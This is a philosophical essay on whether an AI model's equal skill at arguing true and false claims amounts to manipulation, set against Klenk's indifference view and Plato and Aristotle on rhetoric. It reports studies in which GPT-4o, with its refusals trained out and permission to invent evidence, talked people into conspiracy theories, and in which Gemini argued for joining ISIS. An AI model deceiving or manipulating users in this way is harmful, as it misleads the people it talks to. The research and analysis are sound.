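# Whether equal skill at arguing true and false positions shows indifference to reasons

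## The question, the argument and the terms

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Conversations with these programs can change what people believe, and some experiments have found that the programs are no more persuasive when the claim is true. This finding bears on a dispute about manipulation, a morally suspect kind of influence that philosophers define in different ways. One account links manipulation to indifference to reasons, where a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something. If a model persuades people of false claims as easily as true ones, reasons can seem to play no part in how it persuades.

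For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had each of them discuss it with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One participant chose the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed trails of chemicals from aircraft, to control behaviour, and rated it 49 per cent likely to be true. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the theory. It endorsed the theory in its first message, cited alleged classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, and then raised damage to health and the lack of public consent. Afterwards the participant rated the theory 99 per cent likely to be true.

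Other participants talked to the same model, which had instructions to argue against their theory. On average, belief rose by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by about 12 when it argued against it. Few people moved as far as the chemtrails participant. This report calls the pattern "equal persuasiveness", meaning that a persuader moves an audience about as far when arguing for a false claim as when arguing for a true one. Persuasion here means any influence on belief or action through communication, whether by good arguments or other means.

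### From equal persuasiveness to manipulation

The argument that such a model manipulates runs as follows.

1. The model persuades equally well for false claims and for true ones.
2. A persuader guided by reasons would do better when arguing for the true side.
3. So reasons do not guide the model's persuasion.
4. Persuasion that reasons do not guide is manipulation.

It follows that the model manipulates. If guidance by reasons would produce a truth advantage (an extra persuasive effect for the true side), and the model shows no truth advantage, then reasons do not guide it, and by premise 4 it manipulates. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise or show that "guided by reasons" changes meaning within the argument.

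Premise 1 can be tested by experiment. Premise 2 sounds obvious but may not be true. In its favour, Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are not especially gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. True claims should also have more and better evidence behind them, so a persuader who works by giving people reasons should have more to offer when arguing for them. But the researchers also give two reasons to doubt that true claims will persuade better. An argument may not need evidence to be compelling, in which case similar techniques could work about as well for either side. False claims could even have the advantage, because a persuader free to say anything can build the most compelling case imaginable.

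Premise 4 comes from the philosopher Michael Klenk's "indifference view". His *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead counts a model's output as manipulative when it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Under that definition, one would have to examine what the model wrote and how it was likely to affect the reader, because the persuader's indifference alone would not show whether the output was manipulative.

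The meaning of "guided by reasons" may also shift during the argument. The experiment measures how far the audience's views moved, while Klenk's definition concerns why the persuader chose its means. Premise 2 connects the two by assuming that whatever governs the choice of means will show up in the size of the effect. That is a substantial assumption, and the averages provide no evidence for it.

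### Truth and the reasons available

Premise 2 treats the true side as the side with the better reasons. It usually is, but evidence can mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. All the available reasons support the false belief that the meal will do the child good. A persuader who only showed people the available reasons would therefore be more convincing when arguing for the false claim than for the true one. A true claim can also lack support, as when a detective has a correct hunch but little evidence for it until a witness turns up.

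Researchers face a practical version of the same problem, since they have to decide which claims count as false. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards of truthfulness for AI systems, concedes that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism for judging it will make errors. Costello and colleagues note that not all conspiracy theories are false, and they use the theories as a stand-in for claims that deserve little credence. Their participants chose the theories themselves, on topics ranging from the Kennedy assassination to COVID-19. Strictly speaking, the study compares arguing for poorly supported claims with arguing against them.

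So premise 2 is better stated as the claim that a persuader guided by reasons would do better when arguing for whichever side the available reasons favour. This rewording changes nothing for a flat earth, but it might matter a good deal for an unclear historical episode. The reasons there could favour one side only slightly, in which case even a scrupulous persuader would show only a small advantage.

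A false claim can also have some reasons in its favour. Governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, which slightly supports the chemtrails theory but comes nowhere near establishing it. Costello and colleagues ran the model's factual statements through an automated fact-checker, which rated most of those made in support of conspiracy theories as accurate. Some of the persuasion therefore probably worked by paltering, the psychologists' term for misleading someone with individually true statements. The audience receives reasons but not the considerations that outweigh them. A fact-checker cannot settle whether a persuader who does this has "revealed reasons" in Klenk's sense.

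### The model as a skilled persuader

On the rival reading, the experiment simply measured a skill the model has. Costello and colleagues themselves call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use", meaning that it can be used for good or bad ends. Debaters and lawyers have this kind of ability, and few people would call them manipulators for that alone.

A locksmith who can open any door in the street has a capability, meaning something he can do when someone tells him to or when he has a motive of his own. His neighbours cannot tell from this whether he lets himself into their houses at night. That depends on his disposition, meaning what he tends to do when the choice of door or method is left to him. Suppose his instructor marked apprentices only on speed and never asked whose lock it was. Speed was then the training objective, the quantity that training increased. An apprentice could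 still leave that workshop honest, while one taught by an instructor who graded honesty could have learned mainly to look honest when the instructor was around.

A locksmith may open a stranger's door as quickly as his customer's and still care who owns the house. His equal speed shows only that his skill does not depend on the owner. According to the rival reading, the argument from equal persuasiveness mistakenly infers indifference from equal skill.

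The comparison is too generous to the model in one respect, because GPT-4o actually misled people when asked to. A locksmith who breaks into a house because a customer told him to has done something wrong, however he behaves the rest of the time. This is a matter of compliance, meaning whether a model attempts persuasion when instructed to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested compliance with the Attempt to Persuade Eval. One model receives a claim to argue for, a second plays a sceptical user, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade the user, successfully or not. Across 600 topics, from harmless facts to incitement, they found that many leading models often made the attempt even on plainly harmful subjects. In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the user should consider joining ISIS.

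Kowal and colleagues call what they measure "propensity" or "willingness", words that other researchers use for disposition. But their instructions name the claim to argue for, so a model that obeys shows only that it will argue for a terrible cause when told to. That is bad in itself, but the test does not show which causes the model would argue for unprompted.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast between capability and propensity into mathematical form. In a standard model from educational testing, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

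σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability always helps. A tendency such as risk aversion behaves differently, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency and b₁ and b₂ mark the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. (They also adjust the steepness and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1.) Success is likeliest when the tendency falls between the limits.

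They suggest, for example, that a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. If that is right, a persuasion score reflects both skill and willingness to manipulate. Two models could then get the same pair of scores, one by arguing carefully on both sides and the other by manipulating on both sides, and premise 1 would hold for each of them.

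### How a model learns and how it gets its side

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer gives it an enormous amount of writing, and the model predicts each next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Truth matters at this stage only so far as it helps the model predict what people write. People have written pamphlets, sermons and closing speeches for every side of a great many questions, so a model that predicts all of this well will have learned to continue a case for a falsehood as well as the case against it.

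Developers then refine the model for particular uses in a second stage called "post-training". They increasingly look to this stage for improvements in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international expert report. One common form is approval training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and mark the one they prefer, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that score well. The objective is approval, which an answer might earn by laying out good reasons or by sounding confident and agreeing with the rater, and the score alone does not show which.

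Training objectives matter to the argument because the indifference view can apply to a machine without any claim about what the machine intends. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests looking at the function of a means of influence rather than at intentions. He contrasts models that only predict text with possible later systems tuned for effective influence, such as a customer-service chatbot tuned to increase sales, and he thinks such a system could be manipulative whatever its makers intended. Approval training falls between these two cases, because it goes beyond predicting text but aims to please a rater, which is different from influencing a customer.

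The side a model takes on chemtrails comes from the system prompt, not from this training. The system prompt is a written instruction that whoever deploys the chatbot places before the conversation, and users normally do not see it. It gives the model more text to continue from without changing the model's internal numbers. In the chemtrails study, the prompt described the exchange as research on persuasion and specified which side to argue. It instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could and not to fall back on neutral explanation, and it explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence and lie. The research organisation FAR.AI had also trained nearly all the refusals out of this version of GPT-4o, although Costello and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with the standard version.

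The researchers chose which side would be argued and also allowed the worst of the methods used to argue it, so it is hard to infer a disposition from the behaviour.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave the model somewhat more freedom. Their team at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. They counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was. They called their measure of change "persuasive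 efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because the conversations that moved people may have contained both persuasive and manipulative cues. Even in the less directive condition, the researchers picked the side and the model chose only how to argue for it. Klenk's definition concerns that choice of means, so a test of indifference would have to examine how the model makes it.

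## What it means to be indifferent to reasons

Most people who try to influence someone choose a means they expect to work. Klenk gives the example of shouting "Hold the door!" to get somebody to hold it, and nobody would call that manipulation. So wanting to be effective is not enough to make someone a manipulator.

His definition requires the influencer to have an aim, but only to exclude accidental influence, such as the intimidating impression a very tall person can make. The distinguishing feature of manipulation is that the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means.

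Klenk arrived at the condition about reasons because the more familiar criteria for manipulation don't fit every case. Manipulators can have good or bad ends, may or may not play on emotion, and need not hide anything. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even though the buyers know what the smell is for. He thinks all manipulators lack something in the way they choose how to influence people.

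Klenk first defined manipulation, in *(Online) Manipulation*, as "careless influence". He later switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas a manipulator can be committed to his goal and meticulous about his methods. The manipulator is indifferent only to whether those methods reveal any reasons to the target.

### A politician with good arguments

Klenk takes a test case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the most likely way to win. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives a fuller version in which the politician discovers that voters care a great deal about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about the environment at all.

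The voters hear real reasons and may well vote as those reasons recommend. Klenk still counts the politician as a manipulator, because she chose the arguments purely for their effect. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues more generally that someone can manipulate with nothing but good reasons or sound arguments. In one of his cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that only God gives life meaning and that a meaningless life is not worth living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James relied on his cousin's ability to reason and never interfered with it.

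One could reasonably call the politician a hypocrite without calling her manipulative. Her voters got the same arguments that a sincere environmentalist would have given them, so it is not obvious that she wronged them. Klenk reports only a "lingering sense" that such a politician acts manipulatively. But anyone who shares his judgement has to accept that a speaker can give good arguments and still be indifferent to reasons.

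In *Interpersonal Manipulation* Klenk tries to turn this into a test, using two statements about what would have happened in other circumstances:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

An influencer manipulates if either statement is false of her. Klenk added the statement about chosen methods because of a case involving Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*. Suppose that the only way to influence Spock is to send him written proofs. Klenk thinks it should be possible to manipulate even Spock, but proofs always reveal reasons to him, so an influencer could never fail the test by sending one. A proof also satisfies the added statement, though, so the addition does not seem to help.

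The politician is a bigger problem for the test. Her voters respond to reasons, so arguments that revealed none would have won her fewer votes, and she would have chosen something else. Both statements are therefore true of her, and she passes the test. To reach Klenk's verdict, one has to ask what she would do if an empty slogan worked as well as a good argument. Klenk comes close to this when he writes that a manipulator may use reasons but does not pursue revealing them "as a final end". His later definition, based on what explains the choice, handles Spock more easily, because someone who sends proofs only because no other channel is available is not choosing them to reveal reasons. It still needs the proviso that revealing reasons merely to get votes does not count.

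Klenk also leaves some doubt about how much the aim of revealing reasons must matter. He calls manipulators "completely indifferent" to how they reach their goal, but he also asks whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice. A teacher might pick a demonstration partly because it makes the physics clear and partly because it will keep the class awake. She is not completely indifferent to reasons, but the wish to keep her pupils awake may have decided her choice.

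### Aims without intentions

Klenk's definition also covers machines, which need not intend anything, because it appeals to function, or what a thing is for. Some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription, a design known as a "roach motel". Its function is to lock customers in, and this explains the design even if no single person at the company intended it. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is likewise to influence what people watch. Klenk argues that nothing in the process checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

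A person can also manipulate in this way without knowing it. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most successful one. The site's owner wants more sales and may not know that the winning version contains a trick. Klenk thinks we may still say that the owner acts manipulatively, because they are indifferent to how the page gets its results.

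In both examples, a process selects whatever produces the effect, so it is fairly easy to say what the result is for. This is harder to say in the chemtrails conversation. The instruction to persuade gave the model's messages an aim, but it does not by itself explain why the model used alleged laboratory findings rather than some other argument.

### Indifference to truth

Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while his bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true and hides this indifference. For example, a holiday orator who praises the founding fathers may not care what his audience believes about history, as long as they think he is a patriot. What he says might be true. Bullshit need not be sloppy either, since Frankfurt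 finds some of the most carefully made examples in advertising and politics. Klenk stopped using the word "careless" for much the same reason.

Frankfurt does not count "bull sessions" as bullshit. These are informal conversations, often about religion, politics or sex, in which people try out positions to see how it feels to voice them and how others respond. The speakers are not much constrained by the truth, but they are not pretending to believe what they say, and everyone understands that they do not have to.

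Klenk makes no such exception for manipulation. He thinks lovers or bantering friends can manipulate each other even where nobody expects to be shown reasons, and that the setting affects whether the manipulation is wrong. So someone in a bull session who persuades a friend with whatever line works could be a manipulator without being a bullshitter. Frankfurt's exception would not cover most chatbots, because it depends on everyone knowing what kind of conversation they are having. A user who cannot see the system prompt may not know that the model is arguing a position it was given.

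Klenk treats manipulation as a broader category that includes bullshit, but indifference to truth and indifference to reasons can occur separately. A lecturer might present the case for God's existence to a philosophy class. She chooses arguments that will show her students what reasons there are, and she would choose the same ones whether or not God exists. During the lecture, at least, she is indifferent to truth but not to reasons. A health official might check every fact about a vaccine and badly want people to believe the truth about it, then run an advertisement with a catchy tune and a footballer because it tested best. He cares about truth, but revealing reasons played no part in his choice. The Bullshit Index, a measure that researchers have applied to language models, concerns indifference to truth, so a high score would not establish indifference to reasons.

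### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the wrongs that ordinarily decent people, who would never assault or rob anyone, do to friends and family. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, explains that a belief falls short if it is false and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In the 1996 paper, the ideals that matter are the ones the manipulator accepts.

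Klenk objects that many manipulators are not trying to make anyone fall short of any standard. The politician's voters end up with reasonable beliefs. A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it wants them to eat it and is not trying to make them reason badly. Klenk also cites a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. He is pressuring her, but it is hard to say what false belief or unsuitable emotion he is trying to produce.

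Noggle has since revised his view to cover pressure. His "Mistake Account", published in 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it counts acting against one's better judgement as a mistake. The wife who eats the food although she thinks she should refuse would therefore be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that it remains open whether pressure works this way, and Shlomo Cohen questioned it in a 2025 book. The revision does not obviously help with the politician, whose voters may not have made a mistake.

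The two philosophers also disagree about a persuader who has orders to defend a falsehood. Suppose she knows the earth is round but is equally effective at arguing that it is round or flat. On Noggle's 1996 definition, she manipulates whenever she tries to convince people that it is flat, however carefully she chooses her arguments, because she is trying to give them a belief she considers false. She would not be manipulating if she argued for a round earth with relevant evidence, even if she picked the evidence purely for its effect. On Klenk's account, changing sides makes no difference in itself. She manipulates on both sides if she picks arguments only because they work, and on neither if she picks them to show people their reasons, provided that one can reveal reasons while defending a falsehood.

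### What counts as revealing a reason

Klenk says that a means of influence reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to think, feel or act in ways that reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can also make someone aware of a reason, so the means need not be a formal argument.

On this explanation, it is hard to reveal reasons while arguing only for a badly supported claim. Someone who hears only about secret government experiments becomes less likely to believe what the reasons as a whole support. If revealing reasons means helping people respond to all of their reasons, a one-sided case for chemtrails does not do it, even if every sentence is true. But paltering and a good deal of propaganda would count as revealing reasons if mentioning some genuine reason were enough. Klenk does not say which he means, and he acknowledges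 that the notion of revealing reasons needs more work.

Klenk is also undecided about whether something that only looks like a reason to the target counts as one. In one example, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, but all the information Bart is willing to trust favours Donald Trump. Kelly appeals instead to Bart's firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, belongs in office. Given that belief, the donkey does count in Biden's favour. Klenk says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. His definition should settle the case, but he can't apply it until he decides whether the donkey was a reason.

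### Whether the definition is too broad

Klenk cites dressing up for a job interview as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and does not seem manipulative. But candidates usually choose a suit for the impression it makes, and one smart outfit is weak evidence of what a person is like from day to day. Taken literally, the indifference view implies that these candidates are manipulators. Klenk could reply that the suit shows that the candidate takes the job seriously, which is a reason of sorts, but the same reasoning would imply that a lot of advertising is not manipulative either.

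Robbers pose another difficulty. A threat gives the victim an excellent reason to hand over his wallet, and Klenk distinguishes coercion from manipulation partly by saying that coercers care a great deal about reasons. But the robber, like the politician, cares about reasons only because they work. If that makes the politician a manipulator, it is hard to see why the robber is not one too.

Klenk accepts some of this breadth. He says that parents often manipulate small children and that lovers manipulate each other, sometimes without doing anything wrong. On his view, an influence either is manipulation or is not, and whether it is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion instead. This position is consistent, but it makes the charge of manipulation milder. A model that manipulates only in the way a well-dressed job applicant does has not yet done anything objectionable.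 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more broadly one defines manipulation, the less plausible it is to presume that it is wrong.

The same worry applies to language models in general. Klenk concedes that on his view all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, which would remove the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate uses. If a system only predicts text, the aim of revealing reasons arguably never explains its output, whether it is helping with a tax form or arguing that chemtrails are real. Such a system may not count as manipulative, because influence must have an aim and the system may not aim to influence anyone. But this exception no longer applies once somebody trains or instructs the system to persuade. It would then count as manipulative by default, unless training or instructions can also give its choice of means the function of revealing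 reasons. Klenk's account does not rule this out, but he does not explain how it would work.

Other recent accounts of manipulation are narrower or looser. In a 2025 paper, Massimo Renzo requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with the target's efforts to respond to reasons, so a persuader who was merely indifferent to those efforts would not count as manipulative. Cohen denies that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on features such as exploiting a person's vulnerabilities or being hard to see through. The features that the encyclopedia lists from his book do not include indifference to reasons, although he does think manipulation involves treating people as mechanisms to operate.

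Klenk would answer a view like Renzo's with the example of the software that keeps the winning web page. The page may use the same tricks as a dishonest salesman even though nobody intended to interfere with the customers' reasoning. That point is fair, but whether to call the tricks "manipulation" depends partly on what one wants the word for, and Klenk wants a definition that people who design and regulate such systems can use.

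### Applying the definition

For that purpose they need a way to detect indifference. Klenk doubts that the wording of a message is enough, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. A count of manipulative cues, like the one in the Google DeepMind experiments, would therefore not measure manipulation as he defines it.

Klenk tentatively proposes a comparison instead. It sets the method the influencer used against the one the influencer would have chosen, in the same situation and for the same person, if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy suggests indifference. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". An assistant whose aim was to reveal reasons would presumably have said something about what was in the meal and how it might affect the user's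 health.

The comparison works less well on the politician. She used exactly the arguments that a sincere environmentalist would have used, so there is no discrepancy, but on Klenk's view she is still manipulating. The comparison can also make a mistake look like indifference, because a well-meaning teacher with a poor grasp of his subject will choose explanations that a better teacher would not.

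Choosing a standard of comparison is even harder when the side is assigned. Someone who wanted to reveal the reasons about chemtrails would probably start with the evidence against them, which the model in the experiment could not do without disobeying its instructions. By that standard, every one-sided case for a badly supported claim will fail, including those made by debaters and lawyers. If the standard is instead the most informative case for the assigned side, some of the model's arguments might pass and others fail.

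Whichever standard one uses, an effect size cannot replace asking why the persuader chose its means, because the size of the effect also depends on the audience. Suppose Gorin's politician, who does not care about reasons, speaks to people who are good at weighing evidence. She will use good arguments because nothing else works on them, and she will do better when the evidence is on her side. A scrupulous speaker whose audience is bad at weighing evidence might do about equally well on either side. An experimenter who saw only the effect sizes would probably conclude that the politician was the one guided by reasons.

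## Skill on both sides of a question, and the purpose it serves

Plato noticed how much a persuader's success depends on the audience. In his *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor went to any city and competed in speeches for the post of physician, the assembly would appoint him. Socrates gets him to admit that he would be more convincing than the doctor only to people who know nothing about medicine.

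### Belief without knowledge

Socrates has already distinguished believing from knowing. A belief can be true or false, but there is no false knowledge. A teacher of arithmetic persuades his pupils and leaves them with knowledge. An orator in a law court leaves the jury only with a belief, since nobody could teach a crowd about such weighty matters in so short a time. Socrates concludes that the orator needs no knowledge of his subject, only a device that makes him seem, to ignorant people, to know more than the experts.

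Gorgias finds rhetoric convenient, because he can compete with every profession after learning only that one art. He also says that it does good, since he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuade them to take medicine or have surgery after the doctor had failed. If a pupil misuses rhetoric, Gorgias thinks people should blame the pupil, just as nobody calls boxing wicked or drives the trainer out of the city when a trained boxer beats up his father.

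This defence separates capability from disposition, but Gorgias soon undermines it. Socrates asks whether Gorgias's pupils must know what is just, and Gorgias says he will teach them if they don't. Socrates then argues that a man who has learnt building is a builder, so a man who has learnt justice is just, and a just man never wishes to do wrong. But then no trained orator could misuse rhetoric, which contradicts the story of the boxer.

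The comparison with building is the weak step. Someone who has learnt to build can build, but a just person must also want to act justly, and a crook could explain well what justice requires without wanting to do it.

Socrates goes on to call rhetoric a mere knack, like cookery, and a branch of flattery. He says it aims at pleasure and ignores what is best, and that its practitioners cannot explain why their methods work. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before children over who understood food, he adds, the doctor would starve. Only the complaint about aims resembles Klenk's charge of indifference, because a speaker who can't explain why his methods work might still mean well.

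### The best liar

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates talks to Hippias, a travelling teacher who thinks Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus false. Hippias is excellent at arithmetic, so Socrates points out that if asked for the product of three and seven hundred, he could give the right answer faster than anyone. He could also give a wrong answer every time if he wanted to, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident. So the person best able to tell the truth about arithmetic is also best able to lie about it. Socrates repeats the point for geometry and astronomy, and concludes that the truthful man and the false man are the same man, and that Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

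The argument works until that conclusion. Socrates has shown who is best able to lie, but Hippias was talking about who actually lies. Hippias had agreed that nobody can be false without the power to say false things, which doesn't imply that everyone with that power is false.

In the rest of the dialogue, Socrates draws a stranger conclusion from the same mistake. He says that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't help it, and that the same is true of an archer who misses or a doctor who harms patients on purpose. If justice is also a power or a kind of knowledge, then whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates says that he can't agree with himself either.

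*The Sage and the Sophist* summarises the scholar O'Brien's view that the proviso alludes to a doctrine Plato discusses openly elsewhere, that nobody does wrong voluntarily. If that doctrine is true, no good man does wrong on purpose. One can also avoid the conclusion by denying that justice is the same kind of power as running.

### Aristotle's answer

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, rejects Socrates's argument in the *Lesser Hippias*. In Book V of his *Metaphysics*, he says that a false person is one who readily chooses falsehoods, not anyone who is able to tell them. He also rejects Socrates's example of a man who limps on purpose, because that man is only imitating a limp, and someone who really made himself lame on purpose would be worse for it.

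Garver (1993), in *Deception in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, points to a parallel in Aristotle's *Ethics*, where choice, not ability, makes someone a boaster. How much Aristotle blames boasters depends on what they want. He thinks someone who boasts for no further purpose is more foolish than wicked, and that boasting for money is worse than boasting for honour.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* applies the same idea to argument. Aristotle wants speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question, but not to do so in practice, because "we must not make people believe what is wrong". A speaker who has worked out both cases sees the facts more clearly and can refute an opponent who argues unfairly. Aristotle admits that an unjust speaker could do great harm with this ability, but he says the same is true of strength, health, wealth, generalship and every other good thing except virtue.

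Aristotle then compares the honest arguer with the sophist, who deliberately uses arguments that only look good. The same art enables a speaker to recognise both the real and the apparent means of persuasion. The sophist therefore has no special ability that the honest arguer lacks, and is a sophist because of his purpose. Aristotle adds that ordinary language can hide this. In dialectic, which is argument by question and answer, people call someone with the ability a "dialectician" and someone with the bad purpose a "sophist", but in rhetoric they call both honest and dishonest speakers "rhetoricians".

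The remark about sophists concerns how someone argues as well as which side he takes, so it is close to Klenk's definition, which also concerns the choice of means.

Aristotle gives a more general explanation in Book IX of the *Metaphysics*. He says that arts are powers that involve reason, and that such powers can produce opposite effects. Heat can only heat things, but medicine can produce health or disease, because a doctor who knows what cures people also knows what makes them ill. Fire has to burn whatever is dry enough and close enough, but a doctor can stand beside a patient and do nothing. If medicine acted automatically, as fire does, it would have to heal and harm the same patient at once, which is impossible. Aristotle infers that something else must determine which effect occurs, and says it is desire or will.

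Put together, these passages give the following argument.

1. Someone with the art of rhetoric can argue for either side of a question, and can use real or merely apparent reasons.
2. A power to do opposite things does not settle which of them a person will do.
3. Desire or choice settles it.
4. Two people can have the same power and make different choices.

So skill at arguing both sides cannot by itself show a speaker's purpose, and it doesn't prove good character either. Aristotle doesn't set the argument out this way, but each step is his or follows easily from something he says. The argument leaves open whether the skill makes a bad purpose more likely.

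Even if powers have a natural direction, the natural aim of an art need not be the aim of the person who practises it. Garver quotes Aristotle's statement that health is the natural object of medicine, which produces disease only against nature. But Garver also gives the example of a doctor who uses excellent medical ability to get rich from cosmetic surgery on film stars.

### A skill that somebody chose to learn

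Perhaps a person who has taken the trouble to learn to argue for anything has shown that he doesn't care what he argues for. Rhetoric has to be learned, and Gorgias's pupils presumably had some purpose in learning it from him. Similarly, if a man spends ten years learning to forge signatures, his neighbours may reasonably wonder what he is planning.

How much we can infer from the training depends on what else the skill is good for. Forgery has few honest uses, but Hippias could have learnt arithmetic just to get his sums right, and this would also have enabled him to lie about them. Something similar may be true of rhetoric, because a person who learns to build a case and find the flaws in one can do it for either side. Aristotle's two reasons for studying both sides are also respectable, so the decision to study them doesn't distinguish an honest student from a dishonest one.

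The methods a student concentrates on may reveal more. Aristotle complains that the handbook writers of his day taught speakers to arouse pity, anger and prejudice, and said almost nothing about proof. He thinks they preferred courtroom speaking because jurors, who are deciding other people's affairs, are easier to win over with irrelevant material. A student who studied only those methods would give some evidence of wanting to win by whatever means worked. That evidence would be just as strong if he only ever spoke for the innocent, because it would come from his choice of methods.

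### A skill that works only on the ignorant

The cook in the *Gorgias* raises a harder problem. A doctor can heal or harm because he knows the causes of health and disease. A cook who can get children to eat either wholesome or harmful food may be good at persuading children but know nothing about those causes. If rhetoric is like this, an orator who argues both sides equally well has a method that works about as well whatever the reasons are, not a mastery of the reasons on both sides. Aristotle would then be wrong to compare rhetoric with medicine.

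This is a good objection, but it concerns the kind of skill the orator has and does not show what his purpose is. The cook may sincerely believe his pastries are good for the children. Likewise, an orator may think he is showing people reasons when he is only charming them, in which case he is mistaken rather than indifferent to reasons.

A speaker who persuades ignorant people may still have given them reasons. Gorgias got patients who were not doctors to accept treatment. Plato doesn't report what he told them. He may have flattered them, or he may have put his brother's medical reasons into words that a frightened man could follow. Aristotle thinks speakers often have to do something like the latter, because some people cannot follow instruction based on exact knowledge, so a speaker must argue from things that everybody already believes.

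### Whether Aristotle's art is morally neutral

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle regarded rhetoric as a skill in giving good reasons. The entry *Aristotle's Rhetoric* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his art as a neutral tool that good and bad people can use. Hill (1981) defends this view in *The Amorality of Aristotle's Rhetoric* against two scholars who found a moral commitment in Aristotle's text. Eugene Ryan thought parts of Book I were a serious treatise on value, and Lois Self thought Aristotle had designed the art for people of practical wisdom.

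Hill replies by citing some of Aristotle's less edifying advice, such as that a speaker who wants to praise somebody should call a rash man brave and a simple-minded man good. Aristotle also gives an argument that rare things are better than common ones, as gold is better than iron, and then an argument that common things are better because people use them more, without saying which is right. Hill accepts that Aristotle probably wrote for students who he hoped would be wise, but points out that this does not make wisdom part of the art. Hill thinks a speaker can use the art to find all the arguments and then apply the warning against making people believe what is wrong.

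Dow (2014) disagrees in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric*. Aristotle says that only *pisteis*, often translated as "proofs", belong to the art of rhetoric. Dow argues that the word means proper grounds for conviction, and cites a passage from another work where Aristotle says it is difficult to reach any *pistis* about the soul. People plainly do become convinced of things about the soul, so Aristotle must have meant that it is hard to find anything that deserves conviction. On Dow's reading, some manipulative techniques do not count as rhetoric, however well they work. The standard is good judgement rather than virtue, and a speaker can meet it without knowing the truth if he starts from reputable opinions.

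Hill's examples are hard to reconcile with Dow's reading, since calling a rash man brave hardly gives people a proper ground for admiring him. But that reading better explains Aristotle's contempt for the handbooks, which presumably contained tricks that worked.

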